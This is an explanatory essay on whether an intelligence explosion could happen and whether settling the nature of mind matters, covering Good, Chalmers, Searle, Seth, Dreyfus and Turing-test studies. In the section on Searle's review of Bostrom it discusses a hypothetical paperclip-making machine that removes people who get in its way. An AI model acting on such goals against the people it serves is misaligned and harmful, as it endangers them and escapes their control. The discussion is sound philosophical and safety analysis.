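# Debating a technological singularity when people disagree about machine intelligence

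## What a singularity claim says, and what would make a debate about it useful

A technological singularity is a predicted transition in which machines pass human intelligence and then improve themselves, or design successors, until they are far beyond it. The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument for it in 1965. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to it in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide readership in 2005. Critics have called it speculative, or a religious idea in technical language, and some think it rests on a mistake about what minds are. People who disagree about minds often also disagree about whether the prediction is worth discussing.

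Human-level machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to perform at least as well as an average human across intellectual tasks. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), although that term has no agreed definition. Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond that of the most capable humans.

The subject is live in late 2026 because people who build these systems now raise it themselves. In September twenty-two researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", as Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, and Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported. A day before those reports, the futurist Ramez Naam had put the sceptic's case in Naam (2026), *Where’s the “intelligence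 explosion”?*

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the passage that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument then runs:

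1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better at designing machines than any person.
3. If people designed it, it can design a machine better than the best that people can design, and therefore better than itself.
4. The new machine stands in the same position towards its own successor, and so on.

Good did not separate the middle steps of this argument, and Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, spelled out the third. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Chalmers's quotation stops there. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gives the rest of the sentence, in which Good added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it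 under control". Good had therefore raised the problem of control in 1965, although Vinge thought that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences.

The argument starts with an ultraintelligent machine and gives no reason to think that anyone will build one. It assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems. It also assumes that each machine will do what it could do, but a war, a ban or lack of interest could stop the process at any point.

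The largest gap concerns the size of the steps. Suppose, artificially, that intelligence can be measured on a scale where percentages make sense. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. Each machine still outdoes its designer, as Good's steps require, but intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point instead of exploding. Ruling this out requires a further claim, the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue of replies to Chalmers, Awret (2012) writes that the move from greater-than-human intelligence to superintelligence relies crucially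 on this assumption.

### Three senses of the word

Some people who predict a singularity have an argument other than Good's in mind. In a 2007 piece for the research institute MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil's accelerating-change school holds that technology helps produce more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that technological change follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when machines will reach a given threshold. The event-horizon school, represented by Vinge, holds that minds greater than ours will make the future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would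 do, just as you must play at a chess computer's level to know where it will move. The intelligence-explosion school of Good and Yudkowsky holds that technology comes from intelligence, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, much as each fission in a critical mass of uranium sets off more than one other.

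Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone makes a forecast for 2099 by extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI. This contradicts the event-horizon school, which holds that no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts the strong version of the intelligence explosion claim, because progress would no longer follow the old trend once machines were doing the research.

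From here on, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Chalmers calls this the core sense. He distinguishes it from a looser sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable results, and from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense comes from adding a "speed explosion" to Good's argument. Suppose processors double in speed with every two years of design work, as the designers experience time. Once human-level machines running on those processors do the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Physics presumably rules this out, but Chalmers replies that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so even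 a process that stops at those limits could go very far.

Yudkowsky said "singularity" originally referred to an event horizon, and he credited Vinge with coining the term. Vinge pointed to an older use, in Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann talking about "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant faster ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

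In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) found that all the careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Acceleration is growth at an increasing rate, though writers differ over whether the thing growing is intelligence, computation per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point, whether it takes hours or decades, after which human affairs do not go on as before. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts superintelligence and acceleration but not discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier leaps in complexity.

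Eden's formula is useful for excluding things, mostly film plots about robot uprisings. It is less useful as a thesis to argue for, because it combines features of all three schools that Yudkowsky wanted to keep apart. The combination is coherent if each part is read modestly, but not if a speaker moves from saying that the world will be very different after the singularity to saying that nobody can know anything about that world, while still quoting dates from a curve.

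Eden also found that the accounts describe two different scenarios. In one, machines become superintelligent, which writers usually present as a danger. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology, which writers usually present as a triumph over disease and ageing. Vinge had listed both kinds of route in 1993. The machine route was superhumanly intelligent computers, and the human routes were large computer networks together with their users, intimate computer interfaces and improved biology. He guessed that amplifying human intelligence might well be easier. Good's loop works in either scenario, since enhanced people could design the next enhancement, but the philosophical objections to machine minds apply only to the first.

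### Four kinds of disagreement

Some disputes about the singularity are verbal and disappear once the parties use a word in the same sense. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has announced that "superintelligence is arriving". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that superintelligence has no agreed technical threshold, and that Wang's employer, Mark Zuckerberg, defines it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". A critic who takes "every" literally may deny that superintelligence is arriving while expecting the same systems as Wang. If both listed what they expect those systems to do, they would find that they agree.

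Disagreements about the nature of mind are harder to resolve. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as an example. On a simple functionalist theory, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end, and wincing or moaning. Some kind of nerve activity may play this role in humans, but on this theory a silicon android with a state that plays the same role is also in pain. Biological naturalism is the opposing view that minds depend on causal properties of living brains that running a program does not reproduce. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a version of this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He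 argues that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious, and he doubts that computation alone is ever enough.

Seth's claim is about consciousness. He treats intelligence as what a system can do. This is close to a behavioural definition, which counts only what a system does or is disposed to do, not what it understands or feels. Seth could therefore accept every step of Good's argument, and a functionalist could reject it. Whether the dispute about minds bears on the singularity depends on whether a speaker uses "intelligence" to mean only behaviour or also understanding and feeling.

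Naam's disagreement with METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, is empirical. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the blog that published Naam's essay, sets out both positions. Naam argues that AI can so far automate only short stretches of AI research, that such research has diminishing returns, and that progress is not yet accelerating. METR examined Anthropic's internal progress, concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain an acceleration there in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. That guess calls for caution because it rests on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own index of capability. Still, both sides know roughly what data they would need, and would presumably change their estimates if it came out.

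People can also agree on what will happen and disagree about whether they want it. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Someone else might welcome the handover if the machines governed well. Measuring machine ability would not settle their disagreement, which is about how much it matters that humans stay in charge. In practice, people combine forecasts with values. For example, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari's call for a ban on superintelligence relies on a view about what is likely and a view about what would be intolerable, and an opponent could dispute either.

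Philosophers call a disagreement deep when the parties lack shared standards for settling it. Disputes about values can be deep, and the dispute between Seth and the functionalists may be too. Seth writes that there is no consensus on the minimal conditions sufficient for consciousness, so the two sides could agree on every fact about a machine's behaviour and construction and still have no shared way to decide whether it is conscious. The disagreement between Naam and METR, by contrast, may last for years without being deep.

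### When a debate is useful

A debate about the singularity is useful to the extent that it (1) identifies the premise people disagree about, (2) produces a claim that observation could count against, (3) changes someone's probability estimate, and (4) informs a decision. This standard is new, since none of these writers sets out a full one, and readers may reasonably weigh its parts differently.

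The first test draws partly on Chalmers, who broke the argument into premises so that opponents could see what they had to deny and what denying it would commit them to. The replies that Awret introduces show why this helps. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denies that the brain is a computational system that anyone could emulate. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argues that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design machines. A discussion that only sorted people into believers and sceptics would put them on the same side, although answering one objection would not answer the other.

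Vinge did rather well on the second test. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the complex design work needed to keep improving it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, which counts against his timetable but not against his conditional claim about what such a machine would do. The strong event-horizon claim does worst, because if nobody can say anything about life after the singularity, nothing that happens then could show the claim to be wrong.

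Changing someone's probability requires finding a crux, a question whose answer would change their view on the larger question. If a functionalist persuaded Seth that software can be conscious, Seth would have little reason to think an intelligence explosion more likely, apart from his own remark that some forms of intelligence might need consciousness. The same conversation might greatly change the estimate of someone who believes that a machine without understanding could never do original research.

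The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that the twenty-two researchers want companies to disclose how far they have automated their research, regulators to place supervisors inside those companies, and some mechanism for cutting back or pausing work that fails safety standards. The researchers use "intelligence explosion" to mean years of technical progress compressed into months, a weaker claim than Good's. A government can decide whether to require the disclosures without a theory of consciousness or an arrival date. It only has to judge whether such a compression is likely enough to be worth watching for. A pause is a much heavier burden than a disclosure requirement, so before imposing one the government would need to know how likely the compression is and how much harm it would risk to prevent it.

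## The view that the nature of mind must be settled first

Some philosophers and scientists think it is too early to forecast machine intelligence because nobody yet knows what a mind is. Without that knowledge, they argue, nobody can tell how far today's machines are from thinking, or whether current research can produce a machine that thinks.

An essay in The New Atlantis builds this case on how computers work. Engineers design a computer in layers, from transistors at the bottom to icons on the screen at the top, so that you can understand each layer without knowing about the others. "The file opened when I clicked" and a full list of changes in the transistors are both complete descriptions of the same event. Nobody engineered the brain, so it may not divide into such separate layers. Many AI researchers have assumed that the mind does, and that somebody could therefore copy its program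 and ignore the brain that runs it. The essay adds that disputes about AI often make no progress because sceptics talk about the top layer, such as consciousness and emotion, while enthusiasts talk about the bottom one, such as neurons and molecules.

The history of the field gives this view some support. In 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon created Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems by modelling human problem-solving. By the end of the 1970s researchers were finding that precise rules did little to help programs recognise objects or understand a children's story, and they turned to general techniques that learn from data. Later, some enthusiasts proposed to skip the theory and copy the brain neuron by neuron. A critic can fairly say that researchers kept changing what they were trying to copy because they did not know which part mattered.

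People may not need to understand the mind before they build a machine intelligence. Igor Aleksander argued that designing a more-than-human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thinking. Chalmers replied that a brute-force copy of a brain might work before anyone understood why, and that people could learn the theory by experimenting on the copy. Artificial evolution and machine learning might also reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one.

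Ignorance does not favour late dates over early ones either. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that nobody knows when human-level AI will come, and then told everyone to relax because it was so far off. MIRI's 2015 post *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* compares predicting AI with predicting flight in 1850. Someone who knew the long record of failed flying machines had good reason to doubt that one would fly within sixty years, but no good reason to say that flight was centuries away. MIRI agreed that it was premature to guess how far off a solution was while people understood the problem so poorly. Ignorance about the mind is therefore a reason for wide error bars, and a sceptic who concludes "late" or "never" needs an argument that something in particular stands in the way.

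### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument of this kind comes from John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who died in September 2025 (Quillette, *Do Androids Dream?*, 2025). In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

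His example was a program by Roger Schank of Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Suppose a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a person will say no, although the story never mentions it, and Schank's program could answer questions of this sort too. Some researchers concluded that such a program understood the story. Searle argued against them as follows:

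1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. People outside send in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch purely by shape.
3. They send in a third batch, with rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Without telling him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back answers, and the rules a program.
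5. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
6. He still does not understand a word of Chinese.
7. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program is not enough for understanding.

Step 5 matters most for forecasting because there Searle grants the machine everything that an observer could see. He thinks the machine lacks intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something. His English thoughts about hamburgers have this property, but all he knows about the Chinese symbols is which one follows which.

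Searle tried the argument on AI researchers and collected their objections. Some said that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. This reply is less decisive than it looks, because someone who believes that running the program creates understanding can say that the man now hosts an understanding he cannot access in English. Searle can answer only that the man would not notice it. He found the idea absurd, and added that his stomach also processes information, on some description of it, so by the same reasoning it might understand too. The New Atlantis concludes that Searle and the objectors each simply assume their own answer to whether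 the system understands, which seems fair.

Other objectors proposed different machines. Searle replied that if the computer sat inside a robot with a camera and limbs, some of the symbols reaching the man would come from the camera and some that he handed out would move the legs, but he would know none of this and learn no Chinese from it. If the program simulated every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, Searle argued, the man could do the same job by opening and closing valves in an enormous set of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand anything. He thought such a simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause mental states. When objectors combined the robot, the simulated brain and humanlike behaviour, he agreed that anybody would take the result to have a mind, at least until they learned that a formal program explained what it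 did. When they asked how he knew that other people understand anything, if not from their behaviour, he said he was asking what understanding is, not how anyone detects it.

The New Atlantis makes a different objection, that showing one program only seems to understand does not show that every program only seems to. Schank's program existed in 1980 and did very little, whereas a program that could hold any conversation in Chinese would be immensely complicated. Searle had an answer, since he claimed that a person could follow any set of formal rules without understanding what they were for. Still, his example persuades largely because we picture one man with some sheets of paper. It is hard to know how far to trust that picture when the rules might fill a library and a single answer might take him centuries.

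Searle wrote that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too, perhaps using a different chemistry. In a later exchange with the biologist John Maynard Smith in The New York Review of Books, he said his result was that running a program is not by itself enough to guarantee mental contents, not that a computer cannot be conscious.

Searle developed a second argument, which he considered more fundamental. As Preston explains, Searle held that something is a symbol only relative to an observer who treats it as one. On this view, the voltages in a chip are ones and zeros only because people read them that way, so nobody could discover by looking inside a brain that it is a computer. This may be right, but how people read the voltages doesn't change what the chip can do, such as fly an aeroplane.

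The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates two conclusions. The narrow one is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language without really understanding it. The broader one concerns the theory that human minds are computer-like systems. A person could accept both conclusions and still expect machines to outperform people at everything.

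### Searle's review of Bostrom

In 2014 Searle applied his argument in a review of *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more capable than people might destroy them. Hibbard (2014) quotes the central passages in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*. Searle reasoned that a malicious superintelligence is a threat only if its malice is real, that real malice requires consciousness, and that computers running programs are not conscious. He concluded that computers rising up to kill people "all by themselves" are not a real danger, though he allowed that a conscious programmer could build robots that kill everyone in sight. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, summarises Searle's view as being that computers, like other tools, are dangerous only when people misuse them.

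The view is weakest in assuming that the danger depends on real malice. Hibbard replied that the danger of AI comes from its behaviour, and that Searle himself had said behaviour was enough for flying a plane or winning at chess.

Häggström's *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* develops this reply in detail, granting for the sake of argument that the Chinese Room succeeds. Searle had admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. The duplicate would then contain structures that function like beliefs and desires, which Häggström calls z-beliefs and z-desires (the z is for "zombie"). Chess programs already have something similar. A program that tunes itself by playing many fast games against variants of itself may come to rate positions with both rooks on the c-file highly, and it will then tend to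 move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Knowing that this is only a z-desire does not help its opponent. Bostrom's example is a machine built to make paperclips that works out that people will get in its way. If it acts on a z-desire to remove them, they will die just as they would if the desire were real.

MIRI added that Searle had missed what Bostrom wrote. Bostrom defined superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness, and he said in a footnote that the question of "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI also pointed to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because its algorithms efficiently did something nobody intended. Searle had said that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, did not literally play chess because it was not conscious of anything. MIRI replied that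 if you were trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight about to crush you, you would care which moves Deep Blue tends to make, not whether it counts as a chess player.

Others make the same unjustified inference from what a machine can feel to what it can do. Brooks thought AI would remain a tool for centuries because nobody could build a machine with the will to be malevolent. Braga and Logan (2017) make the inference most plainly in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, concluding that AI cannot act because it has no goals, feelings or emotions. But a machine can act without feelings, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating.

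MIRI conceded that a machine might need humanlike consciousness to match people at planning or at modelling other minds, since nobody knows what consciousness does for humans. If so, an unconscious machine would be less capable and perhaps less dangerous, which could rescue the inference. But Searle cannot easily use this defence, because the Chinese Room assumes that a system without understanding gives answers as good as a person's.

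### Seth on life and consciousness

Anil Seth uses biology to reach a conclusion close to Searle's. A program can run on many different machines because engineers keep software separate from hardware. But a neuron's behavior depends on its chemistry, metabolism and history, and its activity keeps changing its structure. The brain may therefore have no separate program that could run on other hardware.

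In Seth's account of where consciousness comes from, the brain continually predicts the causes of the signals it receives, including those from inside the body, and uses these predictions to keep the body alive. Emotions and the sense of being a self are what this regulation feels like to the organism. Even single cells must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive, so consciousness may depend on processes that a digital computer does not have. A computer could simulate these processes without having them, just as it can simulate a hurricane without producing any rain.

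Functionalists often reply with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals. At every stage the person behaves as before and says that nothing has changed. If consciousness required living cells, it would fade or vanish along the way without the person being able to report it, which functionalists find hard to believe. Seth doubts that the swap is possible, because a chip that did everything a neuron does might need its own metabolism, which would make it close to a living cell. The two sides disagree about how much of a neuron's activity matters to the mind, which is still unknown.

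Since Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, his argument puts no limit on how well machines can perform. He also worries that people will build systems that seem conscious but are not. Such systems could mislead the public and still do excellent research.

### Gödel's theorems and computational class

Other critics do predict a limit on what machines can do. As Kossak recounts, John Lucas in the 1960s and Roger Penrose in the 1990s used theorems by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that no single algorithm could capture human mathematics. Gödel had considered formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules of proof. For any consistent system F that includes enough arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence G that in effect states "F cannot prove G". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. The argument about minds then runs:

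1. Suppose a machine could produce exactly the mathematical truths that a human mathematician can establish.
2. Its output would be the theorems of some formal system F.
3. If F is consistent, F cannot prove its own sentence G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

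The problem is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But a system complicated enough to match a human mind might be far too large to check, and people cannot assume that the system describing their own reasoning is consistent, because they make mistakes and hold inconsistent beliefs. Gödel himself argued more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. He did not claim to have proved which.

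Even a successful version would show only that the machine could not establish certain sentences of arithmetic. The machine could still be better than people at designing chips, running experiments or writing software, which is all that Good's argument requires.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord raised a related objection to Chalmers, who had argued that human-level AI would lead to systems as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond mice. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer, cannot solve the halting problem even with unlimited time and memory. The problem is to decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A hypothetical "super-Turing" machine could solve problems that no Turing machine can. Bringsjord argued that Turing-level machines can never create super-Turing machines, so a process that starts with ordinary AI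 can never get as far as Chalmers claimed. He also held that people are super-Turing and AI is not, in which case AI cannot reach even human level.

Chalmers answered with four points:

1. Intelligence does not depend on computational class. If people are Turing-level, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to one class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of it.
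2. The theorem covers only what a machine can create from its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If super-Turing processes are possible in nature, a Turing-level machine that could observe and manipulate them might assemble a super-Turing machine out of them.
3. There is little reason to think that people are super-Turing. Bringsjord has relied elsewhere on Gödelian arguments, which Chalmers thinks fail.
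4. If people are super-Turing, natural processes presumably make them so, and there is no obvious reason why engineers could not use the same processes.

The point about mice and Einstein matters most, because it allows for an intelligence explosion even if Bringsjord is right about what machines can create. His claim is also difficult to test. An ordinary program can store the correct answers to any finite list of questions, so no examination, however long, could prove that a person belongs to a higher class than a computer. The difference appears only across infinitely many questions, and designing a better machine doesn't require answering that many.

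### Skill, bodies and culture

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and continued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), based his argument on everyday skills. Someone making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen looks for a kettle and ignores the number of tiles on the wall. A program working from a list of facts needs a rule to tell it which facts are relevant, then another rule to tell it when that rule applies, and so on without end. Adding facts makes the problem worse because the program has more to sort through.

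Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and trained habits let them sense what a situation calls for without starting from a list. Experts mostly see what to do, without the rules that beginners follow. If that is right, much of human intelligence is skill that nobody can write down as instructions.

This argument made a testable prediction, and it held up well. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had found that programs built from explicit rules succeeded at tasks like proving theorems but struggled with everyday situations. But the prediction was only about rule-based programs. A system that learns from examples does not need anyone to write down what is relevant. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus accepted that neural networks escape part of his objection, but argued that a network would still need something like a human body and human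 needs to generalise as people do. Language models, which have neither, have since learned to handle the children's stories that The New Atlantis still listed as too hard for computers. That counts against applying his claim to all intelligence, though it may hold for physical skills.

In their replies to Chalmers's article, Susan Greenfield worried that AI would leave out understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen that it would leave out the body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn that it would leave out culture. Chalmers responded that his argument does not treat intelligence as mere information-processing, and that someone could define intelligence as understanding and make the same argument. Copying a brain would give a machine human-level understanding, better methods would give it more, and that machine could create successors with more still. If bodies and culture matter, builders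 can put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate a body and its surroundings along with the brain. Heylighen also suggested that machines without values might improve only gradually, because values need a rich environment. Chalmers proposed giving the machines such an environment.

How persuasive this is depends on the audience. Searle would reject the claim that copying a brain in software yields understanding, since he rejected the same claim about the water pipes. The reply about bodies and culture is stronger, but it implies a longer wait. In answering another critic, Chalmers guessed that people could simulate brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century, that capturing the remaining structure might take another century, and that adding bodies and surroundings might take a third. These estimates, which he called seat-of-the-pants, concern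 only the route through copying a brain, but they show how a view about what intelligence needs can move a forecast by a hundred years without ruling out the outcome.

### Whether learning from human examples is feasible

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues gave a mathematical argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagined an engineer who can use any learning method and has perfect examples of human behaviour to train on. Her task is to find a program of limited size that, given a situation, produces something a human might do there. The program only has to beat random guessing by a margin that is not vanishingly small.

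They then proved that an efficient general method for this task would also efficiently solve another problem that computer scientists have strong reasons to think is intractable. The resources needed to solve an intractable problem grow so fast with its size that even moderately large cases are out of reach. Van Rooij and her colleagues concluded that training systems on human data will not produce humanlike intelligence in the near future, and that systems which appear to have it are decoys. They did not deny that thinking is a kind of computation, so a functionalist could accept their whole argument and agree with Dreyfus that the dominant method of the day will fail.

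The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. A general method would have to handle any pattern of behaviour that fits the formal description, including patterns that look almost random. Human behaviour is one particular pattern and probably has a lot of structure. Similarly, machines can learn to label photographs because real photographs of cats resemble one another, but the task would be hopeless if photographs could carry any labels at all. Guerzhoy argued that a repaired proof would need a precise definition of "humanlike" and an account of the learning system's biases, meaning the kinds of pattern it finds most easily.

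This seems to be a serious gap. The theorem may well show that no method can learn everything, but the forecast requires a claim about learning human behaviour in particular. The theorem is also about imitating people, so it does not cover a copied brain or a machine that is good at AI research but bad at imitating people.

### What each argument predicts

These critics often deny both that machines will do what intelligent people do and that machines will understand or be conscious. The table separates these two claims. Its last column gives the kind of evidence that would count against each argument.

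| Argument | Does it limit what machines can do? | Does it limit understanding or consciousness? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's Chinese Room | No. It grants answers as good as a native speaker's. | Yes. Running a program is not enough. | No behaviour would. |
| Searle's review of Bostrom | It rules out motives of the machine's own, but not skilled behaviour. | Yes, for the same reason. | Harmful plans that no programmer intended |
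| Seth's biological naturalism | No | Yes. Consciousness probably requires life. | A well-supported theory on which software can be conscious |
| Lucas and Penrose on Gödel | Yes, in mathematics | Yes. Minds are more than algorithms. | An error in the reasoning, such as the gap in step 4 |
| Dreyfus on skill and relevance | Yes, for systems that rely on explicit rules, or that lack bodies and needs like ours | Only indirectly | Everyday common sense in a system with no body |
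| Bringsjord on computational class | Yes. Machines stay below human level. | Not directly | No finite test of behaviour would. |
| Van Rooij and colleagues on learning | Yes, for systems trained on human examples | No | A trained system that matches people across everyday situations |

### Limits on behaviour and limits on consciousness

An intelligence explosion depends on what machines do, so arguments about what they can't do are relevant to whether one will happen. If Dreyfus or van Rooij were right about every practical way of building AI, an explosion would never start. But their arguments apply to particular methods, so how much a forecaster should lower the probability depends on how likely it is that researchers will find another method or that the present one escapes the objection.

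Searle's and Seth's arguments should hardly change that probability unless, as Seth allows, some forms of intelligence need consciousness. This would be hard to establish, because whenever a machine did new research, a biological naturalist could conclude that the work had never needed consciousness, and a functionalist could wonder whether the machine was conscious.

Their arguments matter far more to what a singularity would be worth. Ray Kurzweil expects most people alive today to live to see humans become machines. "We will be software, not hardware", he wrote, in a line quoted in The New York Review of Books. If functionalism is true, people who moved into software might survive and flourish there. If Searle is right, the program would talk like them and remember their childhoods but would not be conscious. An observer could not tell these outcomes apart. Whether the machines' own welfare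 counts also depends on whether they are conscious, and MIRI named this as the one obvious difference that learning an AI was conscious would make. Anyone deciding whether to upload themselves, or whether to let machines replace people, has good reason to want the nature of mind settled first, but a decision about whether to prepare for machines that can do AI research does not have to wait for that.

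## The view that the nature of mind can be set aside

Other writers think people can forecast what machines will do without first agreeing on what a mind is. They ask how a machine would behave instead of whether it could think.

### The imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing took this approach in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered answering the question "Can machines think?" by defining "machine" and "think". But if the definitions had to follow ordinary usage, the answer would have to come from an opinion poll. He called this absurd and proposed a closely related question in clearer words.

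The new question is about a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place, and whether any imaginable digital computer could play that well.

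Typed messages hide the players' voices and bodies, so lacking skin doesn't put a machine at a disadvantage. The interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample conversation, the player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a chess problem, and takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. The answer is 100 too low, which fits Turing's later remark that a machine playing well would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

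Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines. A person pretending to be a computer would fail at once by being slow at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He replied that this objection does not matter if a machine passes. Passing therefore counts in a machine's favour much more than failing counts against it.

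Turing thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he accepted that he could not drop it altogether, because people would disagree about whether his replacement was fair. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that if behaviour cannot show that a machine thinks, it cannot show that another person does either, so each of us can be sure only of our own mind. He expected most people to accept his test rather than that conclusion.

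Turing did not consider a position in between. Someone might infer that other people think from both their behaviour and their brains, which are like ours. A machine could match only the behaviour. A biological naturalist can say this without doubting that other people have minds, so Turing's reply works only against critics who rely on behaviour alone. He did acknowledge a mystery about consciousness, but wrote that nobody had to solve it before answering his question.

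Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not the standard for passing. The forecast came true late, as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) shows. In that study, interrogators held two text conversations at once for up to five minutes, one with a person and one with an AI system. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used internet slang, interrogators picked it as the human in 73 per cent of games. Without those instructions they picked it in 36 per cent, so they were right 64 per cent of the time, which still meets the forecast. The interrogators were not just guessing,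 since they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23 per cent of games.

The time limit probably matters a good deal. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) ran the game with no limit, and only one participant mistook the language model for a person. That experiment used an earlier model, so it does not show how GPT-4.5 would do in a longer conversation.

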